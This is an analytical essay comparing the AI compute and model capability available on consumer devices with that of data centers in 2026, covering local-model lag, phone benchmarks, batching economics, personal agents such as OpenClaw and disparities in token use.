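The best local model of 2023 answered 23% of the questions, and the best of 2024 answered 49%. gpt-oss-120B averaged 72% across the study's four question sets, weighted equally, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three closed models tested.

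The chat results are less informative than the reasoning results. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a tie as correct. Gpt-oss-120B scored 89% by this measure and GPT-5 scored 82%, so the test probably did not distinguish well between strong models. On the main set of reasoning problems, GPT-5 led 83% to 65%.

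The study also found that the B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max when each machine handled one question at a time. With batches of 64 questions, the B200's advantage grew to about 28-fold for Qwen3-8B and 31-fold for gpt-oss-120B.

These ratios may be too high. The results for Qwen3-8B imply that the M4 Max's graphics processor drew about 350 watts, but Apple lists a maximum of 145 watts for the whole machine. At 145 watts, the B200's advantage for that model would be about 11-fold with batching and would disappear without it. The measurements also leave out cooling and the rest of the data center server.

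In a simulation, the researchers sent easy questions to small models on an M4 Max and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data center. Even when the system chose the right model only 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy than sending every question to the large model. The researchers attribute most of this saving to the smaller models rather than the local hardware. A cloud company could get that part of the saving by running small models itself.

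### What phones can do

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports tests of models small enough for phones. Models had to fit in 8 GB of memory, including the cache for 8,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis scored 41 compressed models, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 GB. The two largest used 6.9 GB each, leaving little for the operating system and other apps.

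Two small models tied for the highest average score, 63 out of 100, across tests of tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. LFM2.5-2.6B used 2.3 GB and took 8 seconds to process a 1,024-token prompt and generate a 256-token answer. Nanbeige4.2-3B used 4 GB and took 21 seconds.

Many of these models need long reasoning to score well. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what the phone could generate in a minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B's score fell from 63 to 18 because it could write only about 850 tokens. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion parameters per token, then led with 47. All the models were weak on factual knowledge, and the best one on the iPhone answered 15% of questions correctly, so a phone model often needs to look things up.

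No one has carefully estimated how far phones lag behind the frontier. Tunguz calculated that Google's Gemma 4 E4B brought GPT-4o's performance to phones after 23 months. That comparison uses one old test of short programming problems, which leaves out most of what people used GPT-4o for.

### Long agent tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its mistakes. This is harder for a small model than answering one question, because errors add up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task less than 1% of the time. Real agents can often notice and fix an error, but small differences in reliability still matter much more over many steps than in a single answer.

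Agents also need more memory, since each file or web page they read adds to the cache. Hugging Face reports that output on recent MacBook Pros slows by 30% to 50% after about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely practical after 64,000. Artificial Analysis found that a 64,000-token conversation does not fit in a phone's memory. Qwen3.5 9B hit a 16,000-token limit on 29% of its answers. Models small enough to run on phones score near zero on benchmarks of long, multi-step work.

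Language models that can run on a laptop improved sharply in early 2026. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026) reports a small test of a coding agent in which three local models from a few months earlier all scored 0%. By April, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B both scored 90%. Three closed models scored 80% to 100%, but one of them, GPT-4.1, was already a year old. Nearly every current model does well on this test, so it is weak evidence of how they perform on harder tasks.

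Other users noticed a similar change. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles reports getting little productive work done with local models until Alibaba released Qwen3.6. Suiche argues in *Local Models Within Reach* that local models, which required careful workarounds in August 2025, had since become the better choice for many agent tasks. These accounts come from enthusiasts who choose suitable tasks and know how to set up the software, so other users may have less success.

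Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested agents on harder tasks. They ran the same open-weight models on a 128 GB M4 Max and on a server with eight H100s, compressing the models to fit on the M4 Max.

| Test | Model | M4 Max | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks in a command-line terminal | MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| The same 80 tasks | gpt-oss-120B | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| 165 research and general assistance tasks | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% |

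Compression lowered scores by about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error, but the M4 Max took 10 to 11 times as long. The models failed most of the tasks on either machine, so the main obstacle to using them as agents was their ability, though speed would matter to anyone waiting for the result. The tests did not include closed models, so they don't show how far the local agents trailed them.

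### Does a constant lag let individuals keep pace?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the consumer study that any new frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year, and adds that billions of people can access models that run on a personal computer. "Billions" is too optimistic for the models in the study, which need a gaming card with 24 or 32 GB of memory. Most PCs and nearly all phones have room only for smaller models.

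Even for people with such a card, the gap in capability can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models appeared in 2024, the frontier gained about 6 ECI points a year, so a model 10 months behind was 5 points lower. At the current 14 points a year, a model with the same lag is 12 points lower. If AI progress speeds up again, home users could fall further behind even if the lag doesn't change.

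The lag also depends on companies continuing to give models away. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from spring 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. Tunguz counts Muse Spark as an open release, but Epoch AI's entry specifically records how users can get the model. So far Alibaba has kept some of its larger models closed while releasing smaller ones that fit on a gaming card. This may continue, because a free small model attracts developers without competing much with the company's best product. If Alibaba and Google both stopped releasing models, people could keep the ones they had downloaded, but the lag would grow by about a month every month until someone else released a better one.

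Memory also limits which models a device can run. Models have improved a great deal without needing larger devices, but some of the best small models now need more memory than a common laptop has. In January 2026 the Japanese technology company Classmethod recommended Qwen3-14B for general chat in Japanese (Classmethod, 2026). By July it recommended Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which take up 19 GB and 14 GB at 4 bits per weight. A 16 GB laptop could run the January choice but has too little free memory for either newer model.

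The memory shortage makes it harder to solve this problem by buying better hardware. TechSpot reports that the shortage has indefinitely delayed Nvidia's planned Super gaming cards, and that the next generation is rumored to arrive in the second half of 2027. If the rumors are right, the RTX 5090 will have been Nvidia's top gaming card for about 30 months by then.

How much the lag matters depends on the task. A model that can summarize a letter or organize a calendar remains just as useful after a better one comes out. Each year, people can do more tasks like these with models that run at home.

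Using a model behind the frontier is a greater disadvantage when a task has an opponent. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Someone relying on a home model several months behind the frontier may be unable to find or fix such a flaw before an attacker with a stronger model uses it. A weaker model could also be a disadvantage in a negotiation or an online auction, where an agent's success depends on how it compares with the other side's.

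## The 2026 totals: consumer devices against data centers

The main datasets of AI chips, such as Epoch AI's, leave out phones, PCs and gaming cards. *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, by the economist DeLong (2026), includes them in a guess that the world's computing totals around 10^10 TOPS, with about 4% of it in data centers and other heavily used systems. This equals about 5 million H100e in total and 200,000 in heavy use. Both figures must be much too low, since chip designers had sold 20 million H100e of AI chips alone by the end of 2025. A better estimate has to start from the devices themselves.

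### An estimate for consumer devices

One billion devices with 40 TOPS each have a combined theoretical capacity of about 20 million H100e (40 billion TOPS ÷ 1,979 TOPS per H100), as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Around a billion phones with at least 30 TOPS will have shipped by the end of 2026, so these phones alone come close to that capacity. Most phones and PCs in use are older and far slower, but there are several billion of them.

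The table multiplies the number of devices by a typical dense 8-bit rating. Low and high assumptions are in brackets.

| Devices | Number in use | TOPS each | Million H100e, middle case | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with at least 30 TOPS | 1.0 billion (0.9 to 1.1) | 40 (30 to 50) | 20.2 | 13.6 to 27.8 |
| Older and cheaper phones | 4.0 billion (3.5 to 4.4) | 5 (2 to 8) | 10.1 | 3.5 to 17.8 |
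| PCs with an NPU | 220 million (195 to 245) | 30 (15 to 60) | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.4 |
| Other PCs, without a gaming card | 1.1 billion (1.0 to 1.2) | 3 (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Gaming cards | 150 million (100 to 250) | 120 (80 to 180) | 9.1 | 4.0 to 22.7 |
| Game consoles | 150 million (100 to 200) | 30 (15 to 50) | 2.3 | 0.8 to 5.1 |
| Total | about 6.6 billion | | 47 | 24 to 84 |

The counts of newer phones and PCs follow from IDC's and Gartner's shipment figures. The other counts and most of the ratings are round assumptions. For example, the 5 TOPS for older phones is a guess at the average for phones ranging from cheap models with no NPU to a 2022 iPhone with 17 TOPS. Microsoft rates the Xbox Series X at 49 TOPS, but many other consoles are slower. The estimate leaves out tablets, televisions and cars.

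The extremes of 24 and 84 million require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 36 to 65 million.

Gaming cards are about 2% of the devices but have a fifth of the compute, and they are the largest source of uncertainty at the high end. Their ratings may be too high. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the RTX 5090 at 209.5 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, which is a quarter of the card's 8-bit rating instead of the usual half. The likely reason is that Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when they add up results at high precision, which is how the H100 is rated. Correcting for this would cut the gaming card total to about 4.6 million H100e.

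If sales followed their trend, designers had sold about 50 million H100e of AI chips by early December 2026. The middle estimate for consumer devices is 47 million, so the two totals are nominally about equal.

The two totals were not equal a year ago and probably won't be a year from now. The AI-capable phones sold in 2026 add about 8 million H100e to the consumer total, and new PCs and gaming cards add perhaps another 4 million. Subtracting these leaves around 35 million H100e in consumer devices at the end of 2025, compared with 20 million in AI chips. Designers will have sold more than 30 million H100e of AI chips in 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Another year of that growth would give AI chips at least twice the consumer total.

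### Compute per person

The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 come to about 5 TOPS per person when divided among 8.2 billion people. The 50 million sold by December 2026 come to about 12 TOPS per person, which is less than a third of the compute of a new phone rated at 40 TOPS.

This makes data centers look less important than they are. Each person's 12 TOPS in a data center are a share of a machine that can hold a model hundreds of times larger than a phone can. Someone who uses AI for an hour a day could also have 24 times as much compute during that hour, if other people used theirs at different times.

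Device ownership is also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Someone with an RTX 5090 has 838 TOPS at home, about 70 times the worldwide per-person share of AI chips. Someone with an old phone may have less than 5 TOPS, and someone with no phone has none.

### How batching works on a large machine

A data center gets much more output from each rated operation than a phone does, mainly because it can batch requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. In its example, each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000.

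At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second from its memory, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack makes one pass for each output token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 869 milliseconds, including a little time for the prompt, whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred.

Other costs do grow with the number of users. Each user's conversation has its own cache of intermediate results, and reading it adds about 0.5 milliseconds per answer. The arithmetic adds about 1.5 milliseconds, mostly for processing the prompt. The rack can do both jobs at once by working on new users' prompts while it generates tokens for others. The time to serve *B* users is therefore whichever of these is longer:

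memory: 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

arithmetic: 1.5*B* milliseconds

With few users, reading memory takes longer than computation, so each extra user adds almost no delay. The two times are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, more users slow everyone down without raising total output.

| Users at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
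| 10 | 11,400 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 667,000 | 380 |

Serving 870 users instead of one multiplies the total output by 580 and slows each user by only a third. Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 test runs of a closely related language model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per step. With these corrections and speculative decoding, a rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second.

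Batching also spreads the price of the hardware among users. At $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, the rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or about $3,600 to $4,100 for each of 870 users. That is about the price of one DGX Spark, which can't hold Kimi K2.6. If each person used the rack for an hour a day, and demand were spread evenly over the day, the cost would fall to around $160 per person.

Long prompts weaken this advantage. With 25,000-token prompts, which are more typical of agents, the rack can serve about 130 simultaneous users instead of 870, because the arithmetic for each prompt takes much longer. The hardware then costs about $24,000 to $27,000 per user, so an agent that rereads large files at every step is expensive to serve even in a data center.

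### Memory, links and software

The cache for every conversation in the batch also has to fit in memory. In Epoch AI's example, an 8,000-token conversation needs about 280 MB of cache, so a 128,000-token conversation needs about 4.5 GB. That is nearly all the memory a 12 GB phone can spare for the model itself. The rack has room for more than 2,000 conversations of that length after loading the weights.

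Adding memory can raise a chip's output by a larger percentage than the increase in memory. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks with the same memory bandwidth and links. Each GB300 has 50% more memory than a GB200 and can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic. When both served DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at 27 tokens per second per user, the GB300 produced 6,182 tokens per second per chip and the GB200 produced 2,189. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the extra memory, which let engineers split the model across the GPUs in a more efficient arrangement that would not fit on the GB200 rack.

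Fast links let many chips work as one machine. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a group of 72 linked chips can do about 1.9 times as much inference on agent tasks as a nearly identical chip in a group of eight. Phones have no comparable links, so a billion phones can each run a small model but can't together run a large one at a useful speed.

Agents depend on memory and links even more than chatbots do. An agent resends its whole history at each step, and the data center can avoid reprocessing that history only if it has kept the cache from the previous step. According to SemiAnalysis, operators therefore send each conversation back to the chips that hold its cache, or move the cache to the chips that will run the next step. They keep idle caches in cheaper memory or on solid-state drives.

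Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours on a server with eight Nvidia B300s. When the server could keep caches only in GPU memory, it had to redo 60% of its work on prompts. Adding shared solid-state storage raised output 3.7-fold on the same GPUs. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had a reason to choose a test that would show a large gain.

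A home machine has less need for such systems because it handles only its owner's conversations. But a cloud company can spread the cost of better software over far more hardware. Nexithon Technologies cites a scheduling system called TaiChi that served up to 40% more requests within its speed targets without new chips. For a cloud company with a million chips, even a 4% gain would be equivalent to adding 40,000 more. Software for consumer devices has to work on chips from Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and a gain on one may not carry over to the others.

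### Hours of use and power

Owners use most consumer devices for only a few hours a day, and seldom for AI. If every device in the estimate ran AI models for one hour a day, their combined 47 million H100e would be equivalent to about 2 million H100e running continuously. Data centers had about 40 million H100e in operation in early December, assuming that installation takes three months, and their owners try to use them around the clock.

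Some people use their own machines heavily. DeLong had a Mac Studio scan a French book and translate it into English, which took five hours. But DeLong points out that many other computers are short of battery power or closed to outside work for security reasons.

Power would be a problem if people used all these devices at once. The devices would draw about 120 gigawatts, assuming 5 watts per phone, 40 per PC and 150 per gaming card or console. GB200 systems with the same total rated compute would need about 40 gigawatts before cooling. The wattages are rough, but they suggest that consumer hardware would use about three times as much power.

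### The Inference Performance Index

The Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in November 2026, estimates how much inference a data center chip can do on a fixed set of tasks, given its arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. The result is in GB300 equivalents.

Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, a GB300 can do about 25 times as much inference as an H100 on agent tasks, although its peak 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times as high. If a company replaces 100 H100s with 40 GB300s, its total stays at 100 H100e, but it can do about ten times as much agent work.

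The estimate comes from a model of how chips behave, so measurements are a useful check. Artificial Analysis tests how many coding agents a system can serve at once while answering each at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a 41-fold difference. The H200 has more memory than the H100, so the index seems, if anything, conservative. Per megawatt, the difference was about 24-fold.

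Such large ratios depend on the task. A trillion-parameter model takes up much of the memory in a server with eight H200s, leaving less room for the agents' caches. A small model would fit easily on either chip, so the GB300's advantage would probably be closer to its 2.4-fold lead in bandwidth over the H100.

Newer chips also make the world's capacity for agentic inference grow faster than its 8-bit compute. Li found that the former grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the latter grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e in the world's stock could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Even if consumer devices and AI chips have about the same number of H100e, data centers are pulling ahead in agent work, because more of their H100e are in machines like the GB300.

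No published benchmark measures phones and data centers on the same scale. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* describes separate tests for data centers, workstations and portable devices. Any overall comparison therefore requires calculations like the ones below.

### Comparing bandwidth and tokens

A fast phone has slightly more memory bandwidth per TOPS than an H100 in a data center. The H100 can read about 40 times as many bytes per second, but it is also rated for about 50 times as many operations. Older phones and PCs have even more bandwidth per TOPS because their processors are so slow.

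This estimate assumes memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second for a new phone, 20 for an older one, 50 for a PC, 350 for a gaming card and 300 for a console. On these assumptions, consumer devices have a total of about 300 billion GB per second. AI chips have about 3,300 GB per second per H100e, or 165 billion GB per second in total, so consumer devices have nearly twice as much.

That lead matters little because data centers can batch requests, so many users share one copy of the model. It also includes a lot of hardware that is useless for language models. About 40% of the consumer bandwidth is in older phones, most of which have too little memory, and in consoles, whose makers restrict what owners can run.

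Tokens are a better measure of what people can get from the hardware. The 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 4 GB, and this estimate assumes it fits on half of the new phones, all the PCs with an NPU and all the gaming cards. At their bandwidth limits, the phones would each produce 15 tokens per second, the PCs about 25 (assuming 100 GB per second for these newer machines) and the gaming cards almost 90. Running day and night, they would together produce about 26 billion tokens per second, half of them from gaming cards.

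An H100 serving 100 users can produce up to about 19,600 tokens per second with the same model. At that rate, the 40 million H100e in operation could produce about 780 billion tokens per second, 30 times as much as the consumer devices. Most AI chips are used for training, research, recommender systems or larger models, but a quarter of the 40 million would still produce over seven times as much.

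| Measure | Consumer devices | AI chips | Useful for estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations | 47 million H100e | about 50 million H100e | How much hardware people and companies own |
| Memory bandwidth | 300 billion GB/s | 165 billion GB/s | How many users the hardware could serve one at a time |
| Tokens per second, 8-billion-parameter model | 26 billion nonstop, or 1.1 billion at an hour a day | 780 billion | How much output people could get from small models |
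| Tokens per second, trillion-parameter model | almost none | 0.5 to 20 billion | How much access people could have to stronger models |

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate for the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The lower figure is for prompts of 128,000 tokens and the higher one is for prompts of 8,000. Dividing these chips' output equally would give each person on Earth between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens a month. A phone that generates 19 tokens per second for an hour a day produces about 2 million a month, so each person's share of the data center output could be larger or smaller than a phone's, depending on prompt length. The data center tokens would come from a much more capable model.

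For frontier models, the share per person is smaller. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the chips that memory production from 2025 through 2027 would allow. Running nonstop, agents using today's top models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents, or one for every 50 to 250 people. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or one for every four people.

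Consumer devices' potential output looks larger when compared with the number of tokens AI companies actually produce. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026. Most were input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, the providers generated about 560 million output tokens per second. Consumer devices running the small model for an hour a day could generate about twice as many at their speed limits, or about the same number at half that speed, which is closer to what laptops achieve.

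People could therefore produce as much text at home as AI companies were producing for them in early 2026, though much of it would be worse. Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, far faster than people replace their phones and PCs.

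## 2026: what a personal agent can draw on

A personal agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of one person, for example by answering email, comparing prices or filling in forms. It consists of a model and a program that stores the conversation, calls the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Where the model and the program run affects how capable the agent is, how many copies its owner can run and who can switch it off.

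### Where the agent runs

An on-device agent runs entirely on its owner's hardware. A split agent runs its program on the owner's computer but uses a rented model in a data center. A hosted agent runs entirely in a provider's cloud, and its owner reaches it through an app or a website.

OpenClaw, a free open-source agent released in January 2026, can work as an on-device agent or a split agent. By May, more than 370,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub. Its central program, the Gateway, runs on a computer the owner controls and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. When the owner rents a model, the conversation history and tools stay on the owner's machine, while calls to the model go to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to ppaolo's *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*.

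Suppose the owner asks OpenClaw to move a dentist appointment. The Gateway sends the model this request, the earlier conversation and a description of each available tool. The model replies with an instruction to open the calendar. The Gateway opens it and sends the model the result, and the two repeat this exchange until the appointment has been moved. The company that runs the model therefore receives some of the owner's calendar entries, but not files unrelated to the task.

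| | On-device agent | Split agent | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Owner's device | Data center | Data center |
| Where the program and history are | Owner's device | Owner's device | Data center |
| Choice of models | Any open-weight model that fits in memory | Any model for rent | The provider's choice |
| If the provider ends access | Keeps working | Needs another model | Stops, and the owner may lose the history |

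An on-device agent needs a fairly powerful machine. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Local models* recommended at least two top-of-the-range Mac Studios, or a computer with graphics cards costing about $30,000 or more. It described a single 24 GB card as adequate only for lighter requests. The October version is less demanding. It describes an installer that chooses a model to suit the machine, and the smallest option needs 8 GB of memory. But it warns that a model able to answer a short question may still fail at an agent's work.

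Nvidia's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B for graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory, and Qwen3.6 27B for those with 24 GB or more. According to OpenClaw, small models are easier to mislead with instructions hidden in a web page or an email. A long list of tools can also confuse them, so OpenClaw has an optional mode that removes the browser, messaging and several other tools, though an agent without a browser can do much less.

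Owners can also combine rented and local models. OpenClaw can switch from a rented model to a local one when the provider returns an error, so the agent keeps working during an outage, though probably less well.

### How many agents each budget supports

The estimates below compare a laptop, a $20 monthly subscription, a $200 subscription and a fleet of one million H100e. An agent counts as running while it generates text or waits briefly for a tool.

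A 16 GB laptop can run Qwen 3.5 9B, which takes up about 4.9 GB at 4 bits per weight. If the laptop has a memory bandwidth of 135 GB per second and uses between half and all of it, it can run one agent at 14 to 28 tokens per second.

A more expensive machine can run several agents at once. *Run OpenClaw Locally On AMD Ryzen™ AI Max+ Processors and Radeon™ GPUs* (Pirzada, 2026) gives AMD's own figures for a machine with 128 GB of memory, which runs Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B at about 45 tokens per second and supports up to six agents. Its chip is available in laptops and small desktops. AMD doesn't give a speed per agent, but if six agents had to share the 45 tokens per second, each would get about 8.

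In AMD's recommended setup, the six agents are two main agents with two helpers each. They share 190,000 tokens of working memory, or about 32,000 each, which is little more than a coding agent typically sends in a single request. The machine takes 19.5 seconds to read 10,000 new tokens, so it would take almost a minute to read a 27,000-token prompt.

Subscriptions are harder to convert because their usage limits don't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 at API prices, which developers pay per token. This assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, with 80% of the input billed at the lower price for text the provider has already processed. On the same assumptions, $20 buys 333,000 output tokens and $200 buys 3.3 million. Opus 4.7 writes about 40 tokens per second, so these amounts would take it 2.3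 hours and 23 hours.

Subscribers may get more than this, since companies often sell subscriptions at a discount to API prices. The high estimates in the table are based on a guess that subscribers get ten times as much use for the same money.

The best evidence for the fleet is the coding-agent test in which a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the test replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public software projects. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens. Nvidia reports that, for these figures, three-quarters of requests had to receive at least 30 tokens per second, and 95% had to start receiving an answer within 10 seconds.

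One million H100e is about 400,000 GB300s or one million H200s. The GB300s could run 23 million of these agents, and the H200s could run 1.4 million. The real difference may be smaller, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and thinks the H200 result has more room to improve.

Another test gives a similar result for new chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes replaying real coding sessions whose requests had a median length of 88,000 tokens. Eight B300s, close relatives of the GB300, handled 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip. At that rate the fleet could run about 19 million agents, though the test did not require a minimum speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* points to memory as the main limit. The B300s could cache about 43 million tokens of conversation. Eight B200s could cache 22 million and had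 to fetch much more from slower memory, even with only 196 sessions.

The best closed models need more hardware. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s. Li and Bye's estimates imply that the world's chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on today's top models. If the same ratio holds for the fleet, it could run 0.4 to 2 million agents on the top models.

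| Resource | Model | Agents running nonstop | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 16 GB | Qwen 3.5 9B | 1 | 14 to 28 |
| AMD machine with 128 GB | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 1 to 6 | 45 for one, perhaps 8 for each of six |
| $20 a month | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.003 to 0.03 (2 to 23 hours a month) | about 40 |
| $200 a month | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.03 to 0.3 (23 to 230 hours a month) | about 40 |
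| One million H100e, all H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.4 million | at least 30 |
| One million H100e, all GB300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 million | at least 30 |
| One million H100e, all GB300s | Top closed models | 0.4 to 2 million | about 30 (assumed) |

A subscriber can run ten agents at once, but they will use up the month's allowance ten times as fast. A home machine has no monthly limit of this kind. With the same mix of input and output, AMD's machine could write about 82 million tokens a month, about 25 times what $200 buys from Opus 4.7 at API prices, though with a much weaker model.

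People can also rent a cheaper model, such as Kimi K2.6, which costs about a fifth as much as Opus 4.7. At 35 tokens per second, $200 would pay for about 130 hours of its output, close to a full-time working month.

The fleet could run roughly 1 million to 60 million times as many agents as a $200 subscriber, using comparable models. Most of that difference comes from how much more the fleet's owner spends. At the prices Anthropic and Google have paid for compute in 2026, renting one million H100e would cost $0.9 billion to $3.3 billion a month, or about $400 to $8,000 a month for each top-model agent. An agent running nonstop at the $200 subscription's rate would cost $600 to $6,000 a month. These ranges are too wide to show which is cheaper, but they don't suggest that the fleet's owner pays thousands of times less per agent.

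A lab that runs agents on its own models avoids paying another company's profit margin. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI has a gross margin of about 50% on its models, in which case OpenAI's own agents cost it about half what customers pay. But a lab also needs much of its compute for training and serving customers. Anthropic had slightly more than one million H100e at the end of 2025, but it could not have used all of them to run its own agents.

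### How unequal use already is

OpenAI's researchers are probably among the heaviest users of agents. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. The chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August.

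Epoch AI found that the median was doubling every month. At that rate, it would have passed $6,000 a day by early December, though growth that fast may not have lasted.

Other technology companies give their staff far more tokens than a consumer plan provides. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's total comes to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

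| User | Output tokens a day |
|---|---|
| $20 subscriber using the full allowance | 11,000 to 110,000 |
| Average Meta employee | about 1 million |
| Apple engineer at the $300 limit | about 5 million |
| Median OpenAI researcher, August 2026 | about 10 million |
| OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile | about 120 million |

The table converts spending to tokens at Opus 4.7's prices, except for Meta. OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's own models, so their real token totals could be quite different.

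Most consumers use less than a full $20 allowance. AI companies generated roughly 560 million output tokens per second in early 2026, which would be about 48,000 a day for each of one billion consumers. Businesses and programmers used many of those tokens, so typical personal use must have been lower.

OpenAI's figures on working time show a smaller gap than its figures on spending. In August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock. A $200 subscriber can keep an agent running 3% to 30% of the time.

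A person's time also limits how many agents they can use well. OpenAI found that when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. A person with a hundred agents would spend much of the day answering their questions.

Staff at a lab may also get better models before anyone else. Willison guesses that spending rose sharply in late July because OpenAI employees had gained access to the model that the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers could not yet buy it.

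### Can people rent what they cannot own?

OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models on rented chips, and people who only use such models may have even less need to own chips. Anyone with a bank card can pay to use many of the same models that large companies use, and several companies compete to supply them. If prices also keep falling, a person loses little by not owning a data center.

The price of a given level of capability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A co-founder of Artificial Analysis estimated in a talk that costs fall 10- to 100-fold within 6 to 18 months, according to Conffab's summary, *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

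Chip rental prices, by contrast, have risen. By May 2026, GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI, which considers growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rental prices in April. Prices were still rising in the autumn, when IntuitionLabs compared providers' published price lists.

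| Product | Earlier price per H100-hour | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, reserved blocks | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 | 15% |
| Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 | 21% |
| Lambda, eight-GPU server | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 | 33% |

Shopping around for GPU rentals still saves money. Akash Network, a rental marketplace, listed an average price of $2.73 an hour in November, less than half of Amazon's reserved price. Akash attributes the price rises in early 2026 to on-demand capacity effectively selling out.

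For a task that today's models can already do, even a 40% price increase is small compared with how much the price could fall. If a $10 task becomes nine times cheaper in a year, it will cost $1.11, or $1.56 if providers add 40% to cover more expensive chips.

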